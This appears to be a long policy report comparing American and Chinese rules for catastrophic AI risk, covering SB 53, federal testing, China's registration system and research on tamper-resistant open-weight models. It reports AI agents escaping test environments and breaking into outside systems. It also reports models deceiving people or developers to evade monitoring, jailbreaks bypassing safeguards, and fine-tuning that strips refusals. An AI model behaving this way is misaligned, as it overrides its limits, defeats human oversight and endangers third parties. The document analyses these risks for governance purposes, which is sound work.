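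Test results support the American warning better than the French case does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in 2025. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading US models. Knight and Singer report that when the testers used standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time and comparable American systems did so 8 percent of the time.

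These figures describe an old model from one company, and some Chinese developers have since become more careful. Science and Technology Daily reports that Moonshot AI removed data on cyberattack and defence from two stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. It also reports that Tencent excluded material on exploiting software flaws from the training of Hy4, released in November, but kept what a model needs to find and repair them. The newspaper offers no independent test of either model. If the reports are accurate, Bessent's statement that Chinese models have no guardrails is out of date.

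A high rate of harmful answers does not by itself mean a high rate of harm. A simple estimate of the extra harm from a model would be

n × a × u × L

where n is the number of people who try to misuse it, a is the share of them who get the help they want, u is the amount by which that help raises their chance of success, and L is the damage from a successful attack. The jailbreak test mainly measures a. A model that answers every dangerous question does little extra harm if its answers are useless or easy to find elsewhere.

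The test can also make a well-guarded model look safer than it is. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of working, a person who tried ten times would have about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the provider of a hosted model may close the account before the tenth, but nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the model.

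How useful the help is depends on the model's abilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in cyber abilities. An institute chart that OpenAI published with its account of the July attack compares the two groups on long attacks against practice networks. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match the leading models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

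This estimate compares open models with leading ones, so it differs from McGuire's eight-month American lead over China. It also measures skill on practice networks, which may be easier to attack than a company whose security staff respond. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the public models of July may have been less capable than it was.

The gap gives defenders a warning period. If a leading hosted model finds a flaw in hospital software, the manufacturer has perhaps 4 to 7 months to repair it before anyone can download a model with similar skills. That is enough time for software that receives regular updates, but it would not have protected the oldest refrigeration controllers in France, whose manufacturer had stopped making them and no longer issued repairs.

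### Whether AI helps novices with biology

A biological attack is the gravest danger that officials in both countries mention, and all the evidence for it comes from tests. The best is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

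The result is reassuring but imprecise. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and the groups were nearly equal in size. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect of AI runs from a 10-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a 7-point increase. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the AI could have doubled the success rate without the researchers detecting it.

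The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no known trial of the same kind has tested the much stronger models of 2026. The trial tested novices, so its results don't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacked one particular skill. Completing a sequence of laboratory tasks also does not amount to making and spreading a weapon.

Other tests have found more cause for concern, but they measure what models know or will say. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, tested 18 models in seven areas of risk and identified biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to Knight and Singer. It also found warning signs that several would deceive people strategically. These results may look worse than those of the trial because a model can answer virology questions well while the person using it still fails in the laboratory.

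Chinese and American researchers have reached similar conclusions about the information the models contain. Neither country has public evidence that a model from the other has helped anyone make a biological weapon.

### Copying and theft

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" theft through distillation. They said Chinese developers used a grey market of intermediaries to get round American companies' restrictions. According to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, the agencies argued that distillation was the critical core of the Chinese companies' model development.

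The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which alleged that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can count such exchanges in its own records, so the figures are good evidence of heavy use under false names, but weaker evidence of what the laboratories did with the answers. A company might use the answers to train its own model, a method called distillation that can be legitimate in research, or only to compare that model with Claude.

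Bessent has claimed more direct proof, saying in July that the US government was finding the "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bessent Says Trump Administration Will Scrutinize Open Source AI Models*. A distinctive trace of Claude in a Chinese model would suggest that its developer had trained it on Claude's answers, but the model might also have picked up the trace innocently from the internet, which is full of text that American models wrote. Independent researchers would need to see the examples to judge.

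Beijing rejects the accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on the development of China's AI industry, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology. Neither statement addressed the figures on accounts and exchanges.

Even if the accusations are correct, they mostly describe commercial harm to American companies. *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reported that Bessent's threat of sanctions in July was about the theft of intellectual property. Someone could plausibly use a copied model that lacks safeguards to cause harm, but no public case shows this happening.

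The evidence on outright theft is thinner still. In October an American start-up said it had used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, according to *Si une bande de gamins peut faire ça* (Baba Aissa, 2026), but the matter had reached the US government before the press reported it. Google's security researchers have separately warned that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code. Anthropic wants China kept behind in AI, partly for safety, but keeping it behind will be much harder if outsiders can steal an American laboratory's best model.

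### Who discloses and who does not

Most of the detailed evidence about agents and hosted models comes from American companies, and nothing comparable has come from Chinese ones. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents, perhaps because their agents are less capable or because they run fewer tests of this kind. They may also have had accidents they did not notice or announce. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it does not establish that American agents are more dangerous.

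Whether misuse becomes public also depends on the type of model. Anthropic could report on GTG-1002 because it could see the attackers' requests, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see requests made to downloaded copies. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore probably underreported, though any particular accusation still needs evidence.

American disclosure has also been incomplete. OpenAI chose the week that outsiders would review and chose not to name some affected services. Much of the detail about the delay in Australia became public only because a senator asked for the government's correspondence.

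Companies that disclose accidents also risk having the disclosures used against them or their country. Science and Technology Daily used published American findings about Gemini and other models to argue that the United States was the careless country. A Chinese developer that admitted one of its agents had broken into a foreign hospital could expect American officials to use the admission in the same way, perhaps as grounds for new restrictions. It has good reason to say nothing unless its own government requires a report.

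## What each government now requires of its own AI developers

In the United States, the binding rules on catastrophic risk come from the states, chiefly California, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary testing agreements and promises from companies. China's binding national rules require a company to test and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public, but they mostly cover the content of the model's answers to users. China's guidance on weapons and loss of control is not binding.

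Bessent wants the two governments to compare how they test models before release. An official explaining either country's system would need to say which developers and risks it covers, whether duties begin before release, whether harm to foreigners counts, and who checks compliance and punishes violations.

### State law in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

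The threshold is high enough that a popular and capable model can fall outside the law. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about one twenty-fifth as many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about one-twentieth. The definition is not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model in California might have the same duties, though the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in China.

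The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size and the cause of the harm. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute materially to it in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
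- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item covers an agent that attacks a power grid by itself, but it does not clearly cover a criminal who directs a model through the same attack step by step. In the spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group, people checked the AI's work, and a lawyer could argue that this was meaningful oversight. Expert-level help with a weapon qualifies even if a person is in charge throughout.

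A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds to that risk. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This last duty is valuable because an agent can escape from a company's test network long before the company sells it.

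However, nobody has to approve the release. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the higher category. The law's whistleblower protection may be a stronger check, because staff who assess these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to state or federal authorities, and the company cannot lawfully punish them for it.

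The law's definition of catastrophic risk appears to cover harm abroad. It has thresholds for the number of people harmed and the monetary damage but no geographic limit, so 60 deaths in Chengdu would meet it just as 60 in Fresno would. The legislature was probably not thinking of harm abroad, and there is no known court ruling on the point. Still, an American delegate could accurately tell Chinese officials that the largest US developers must assess risks to human life under a law that does not exclude Chinese lives.

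The reporting rules are less helpful to foreigners. A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text is unclear on whether that authority could be foreign. The state may pass reports to the federal government but has no duty to warn another country. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

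Many accidents would not have to be reported. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and did little damage, so on a plain reading the break-in was not a critical safety incident. The attack on Hugging Face might count as one under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, but only if the deception was aimed at OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report the theft of a model's parameters only once it has led to death or bodily injury, when it would probably be too late to warn the country where the thieves were using the model.

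New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Large developers will have to publish frameworks, describe in detail how they test for catastrophic risk, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The act applies from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to follow most of it.

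According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the New York bill would have covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. California has no such condition. The difference matters for exported risk because a developer could nearly always say that an attack on a foreign hospital was the attacker's doing rather than a probable result of releasing a chatbot.

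### Federal testing without a federal duty

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The closest thing to a federal testing rule is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

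The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. A developer could refuse to take part, or take part and release the model regardless of what the testers found, without breaking the order.

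The order covers models based only on their cyber abilities, so one that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The order is mainly about securing American networks, and most of its deadlines concern federal computer systems, which may explain this odd gap in a safety rule.

Officials also chose not to publish the testing framework. Several developers reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. McGuire called this baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". In talks with China, American delegates would struggle to present the federal framework as a best practice if they could not say what was in it, though they could still explain how the agencies divide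 the work.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, covers more kinds of risk, also through voluntary agreements with developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agreements provide for tests before release that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the June order's assessments may build on them. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments. The list does not include Meta, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes these companies as every major American frontier laboratory.

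On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, in Czech). An executive order he signed the same day changed the technology's official name and placed no obligations on companies.

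The accord gained some substance on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
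| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

One aim of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This addresses accidents like the one in Australia better than SB 53 does, because it does not depend on how many people are hurt. But each company will write its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor, and the announced terms include no penalty. In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). According to iDNES.cz, its job is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, which is different from inspecting companies.

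Voluntary promises can still acquire legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Suppose a hospital sued a developer whose AI agent had damaged its records, and the developer had never hired an outside auditor. The hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful company would have hired one, since six of the developer's competitors had promised to. A foreign hospital might be able to make the same argument if an American court agreed to hear the case.

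### How the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended

The federal government can also use other powers, including export controls, when it is concerned enough. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both products for everyone.

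Accounts of how this ended differ, partly because the government first relaxed the order and then lifted it. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) puts their number at around 100 and notes that Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Its letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, stated that exporting them no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic kept consulting the government about admitting others.

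The accounts also differ on what Anthropic gave in return. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report of the letter, Lutnick said he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could restore them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents similar commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation and does not mention that warning.

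Both accounts can be accurate. The formal restriction ended completely on 30 June, and no licence has been required since. Anthropic's promises are voluntary in that no statute requires them, but the company made them to a department that had just shut down its best products and kept the option of doing so again. Anthropic therefore faces considerably more pressure than the signatories of the September accord.

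It is less clear that the order addressed a real danger. The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, though it also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and thought highly of both.

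An order like this is a poor response to exported risk because it treats foreigners as potential misusers of the model, when they may also be victims of its misuse. A ban on foreign users would not have stopped an American criminal from using Fable 5 to attack a Chinese bank, but it would have cut off the bank's own security staff. In practice everyone lost access, and the new filter protects people in both countries. But a Chinese official looking at the order's legal basis would see an export control, a kind of measure Beijing already distrusts.

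The order also changed how other companies behaved. After talking to officials, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, which it called a poor long-term arrangement. So American developers sometimes need something close to government permission before releasing a model, but no published rule specifies when.

### Why the American rules could change soon

A promise to China about American safeguards would rest largely on state laws that the administration has tried to weaken. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission later sought comment on a statement that federal policy could override some of them. The California and New York laws remain in force for now. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)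 explains that neither federal step is a statute, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that displacing the two states' laws would generally take an act of Congress.

Congress may write its own rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced this summer, would use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would give the federal government explicit legal authority to do what it did to Anthropic through export controls, and would apply to American users as well as foreign ones.

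The bill originally would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She had not released the new text by the end of November. Democrats will control the new Congress and Trump can still veto bills, so the outcome is hard to predict. American officials could describe today's rules to their Chinese counterparts but could not promise that they would still apply in a year.

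### China's registration system and the developers it misses

China's central rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration enforces them with other ministries. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Unlike the American arrangements, this step is compulsory, and a product can fail it. Sheehan describes the wider system as the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulation, and thinks it has not dramatically slowed innovation.

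Article 2 of the measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Shenzhen company could train an agent for its own engineers, or sell a hosted model only to customers abroad, without having to give the government an assessment under these rules. That is nearly the opposite of what limiting exported risk requires, since foreigners might be the only people exposed. Most leading Chinese developers also want customers at home, which narrows the gap. It is widest for models that companies use internally, and the worst American accident began with internal use.

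In the assessment, according to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A technical standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into measurable tests covering 31 kinds of risk, from the training data to monitoring after release. "GB/T" means that the national standard is recommended, but a company that wants to register has a strong reason to follow it. Nothing in those broad categories directly measures whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

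The measures regulate what happens after release more strictly than American law does. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must restrict or end that user's service, keep the records and report to the authorities. Regulators can inspect providers and order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. California has no equivalent duty to report a dangerous user, although some American developers do so voluntarily. The Chinese duty would apply to a dissident as well as to a criminal planning a cyberattack, which is one reason American officials would not want to adopt it in full.

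China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its new passage on AI calls for better risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. This gives regulators a basis in national law for stricter rules later, but the passage places duties on the state and sets no test that developers must pass.

### Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk

Chinese authorities address the gravest dangers of AI mostly through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team, covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and the loss of human control. It also recognises that people could misuse open-source models, and it proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. Developers are not required to follow the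 framework, but it guides the people who write the technical standards, so its ideas may later appear in the tests for registration.

The same committee has issued emergency guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that providers monitor inputs and outputs automatically. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. In February 2025, the government's National Emergency Response Plan had already listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious disease, as an area for monitoring and prevention. California defines what counts as an incident but does not rank incidents by severity. If the two governments tried to agree on severity levels for the incident channel, China could offer its four levels as a first draft.

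AI agents are starting to get their own rules, including the instructions on improper behaviour that regulators issued in May 2026. Sheehan lists "emerging safeguards on agentic AI" and strict rules for companion chatbots among the newer uses of the registration and standards system. It is still uncertain to what extent the safeguards for agents are compulsory.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and only lay the groundwork for preventing catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy, which commits the company in advance to specific precautions if a model passes a specific level of danger. SB 53 already requires roughly this of large developers. Several of these researchers work at Chinese universities, so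 their proposal is a sign that the California approach has some support inside China.

The documents from the United States, Europe and China describe the same dangers in similar terms, and the researchers see the three converging on these policies. The legal requirements have not converged far. A developer in California can be fined for ignoring its own policy, while a developer in Beijing does not have to have one.

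### What developers do beyond the rules

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to continue red teaming afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added five companies and a pledge to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk fields. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that this pledge may refer to catastrophic misuse.

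That month the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with two warning levels. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and supervision before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release. One red line in biology is making harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework lists standard tests of biological knowledge for judging how close a model is to that line.

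The laboratory tested 18 models under this scheme. None crossed a red line, and none passed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most passed the yellow line for persuasion, and the evaluators could not rule out that most had also passed it for biology and chemistry. The results are of little use for judging the models of late 2026, which are far better at hacking. But they show that a Chinese institution can test foreign and domestic models against published limits, which is the sort of work Bessent wants to compare.

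Other Chinese tests have covered hacking in more detail. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without training could get complete attack code. An American tester would ask much the same question, so this is a promising subject for exchanging methods.

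Few companies publish such results about their own models. Concordia credited five of the ten companies with reporting safety evaluations, but one test would have been enough to qualify. The other five may still have tested their models, because registration requires it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested for catastrophic risks. Publishing nothing is legal in China, whereas California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a covered model.

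Companies differed in the same way in how they followed an earlier international pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one by then. Zhipu, now called Z.ai and the only Chinese company among the original signatories, did not. This suggests that voluntary pledges in China have produced less that foreigners can read, though one missed deadline is weak evidence about an entire industry, and the American frameworks varied in how much they committed their companies to.

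### The five questions side by side

| Question | US state law (California) | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Those that volunteer | Those offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Which risks? | Deaths or serious injuries of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Hacking under the June order; also biology and chemistry in CAISI tests | Mainly content, discrimination, rights and reliability; weapons and loss of control in non-binding guidance |
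| Duties before release? | Publish a framework and, by release day, a summary of assessments; no approval needed | None in general; up to 30 days' access if the developer agrees | Security assessment and registration, for services that can influence public opinion |
| Does harm abroad count? | Apparently, since the definition names no place | Not addressed in the June order | Not addressed in the registration rules, which protect the public at home |
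| Who checks and punishes? | Emergency services office receives reports; attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | CAISI and NSA test; no penalty for refusing; export controls in exceptional cases | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries, which can refuse registration or suspend a service |

### One cyberattack under each country's rules

Suppose a criminal gang uses a hosted American model to shut down hospital systems in Chengdu, and 60 patients die. The developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, so it had to publish its safety framework and risk assessments before releasing the model. It may also have let CAISI or the NSA test the model, though testing was voluntary. Even if the tests had shown that the model was very good at hacking, the company could have released it.

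After the attack, the developer's duties depend on how closely the gang controlled the agent. If the gang gave the agent a target and left it alone, the deaths probably make the attack a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if more patients are in danger. If gang members directed each step, the developer can argue that people supervised the attack and that it has nothing to report. If the attack killed 40 people and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have a good argument in either case that it has nothing to report.

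Under SB 53, California could fine the company for a late report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its own framework, but not for the deaths themselves. Federal prosecutors could pursue the gang, since the June order directs them to prioritize crimes that use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law covers a computer abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications, which may be hard to show for a hospital in Chengdu. The Commerce Department could again restrict foreign access to the model, though that would not stop any American gang members.

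If the countries were reversed, the model would come from a company in Hangzhou and the hospitals would be in Texas. If the company also offered the model to the Chinese public, it would have registered the model and passed an assessment, but that assessment would mostly have tested what the model says about politics, discrimination and people's rights. Once the company discovered the gang, Article 14 would require it to cut off the service and report to the Chinese authorities, even if nobody had died. This assumes that officials would treat an attack on Texas as illegal under Chinese law, which they should, because China prohibits attacks on computer networks. Regulators could also suspend the service if the company did not cooperate.

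China's 2023 generative AI measures do not apply if the company sells the model only abroad. The company would still have the emergency guidelines and any commitments it signed, but neither sets a penalty for ignoring them. The Chinese police could still investigate the gang if any of its members were in China. Neither California's law nor China's 2023 measures would require anyone to tell the hospitals' own government where the attack came from.

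## Whether openly released models can be brought under safeguards

Nobody can recall or monitor copies of an open-weight model once they are downloaded, so its safeguards have to work before the developer publishes it or keep working in the downloaded copies. The second is difficult because anyone with a copy can train it further, and a modest amount of extra training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

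In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 small open-weight models, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against it. For each model and method, they searched for the most damaging settings, ignoring any result where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. They rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

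These scores mean that a developer should not count on refusals to keep a stronger open model safe. Small models contain little dangerous knowledge, so the scores are not evidence that any of the 21 could help someone build a weapon. Developers' claims about hardening also deserve suspicion. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best defence lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked it.

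### What a developer can do before release

A developer can test a model by altering it as an attacker would. Its staff would remove the model's refusals, train it further on relevant literature, connect it to a search tool, and then measure what it can do. A test of the unaltered model might show only that it refuses harmful requests. Even the tougher test gives a minimum estimate of the danger, because someone may later find a better way to alter the model.

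The tests should also cover what the model does as an agent. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other organisations' websites. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, Moonshot could not shut down a copy that broke out on someone else's computer.

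Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it first to selected organisations, then to the public as a hosted model, and publishing the weights last. They can reverse every stage except the last. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Staged release protects better against hacking than against biological threats, because a delay of a few months is long enough to repair a lot of software but rarely long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

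Finally, a developer can withhold the weights of its most capable models. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, and Ding and Anderson connect this with Beijing's proposed export rules. Safety may not have been the reason. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that Alibaba had already kept an earlier top model closed, apparently for business reasons. But the idea that models become dangerous past some level of capability has support inside Chinese companies. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

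### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous information that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to put harmless documents back in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

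The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning this knowledge, and did so for more than ten times as long as models given safeguards only after training.

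This is the best result so far for open-weight safety, but it has a large gap. A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of such material helped, but every defence failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passages. A filtered model could therefore still help someone who had already found the right papers, though it would be less useful to someone who knew nothing about the subject.

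The attack in the experiment took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, so the computing power required would not deter anyone, but O'Brien and colleagues think the need for good training material might. The harmless stand-in material and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A government could easily pay such a sum, which suggests that filtering protects mainly against individuals and small groups.

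In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train each model on to bring it up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered text.

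| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are hundreds or thousands of times larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's original training data. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, so a developer that used it to suppress knowledge of pathogens might lose some customers in medical research.

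Filtering alone looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which a model can achieve partly by learning the style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer hard questions about threats, which takes more specific knowledge. A government that wrote "tamper-resistant" into a rule would have to say which of these measures it meant.

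Filters also make mistakes. Dangerous sentences turn up in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words or phrases and keeping the rest. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers instead confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training and then delete that part. An earlier version of this second method worked even when the developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

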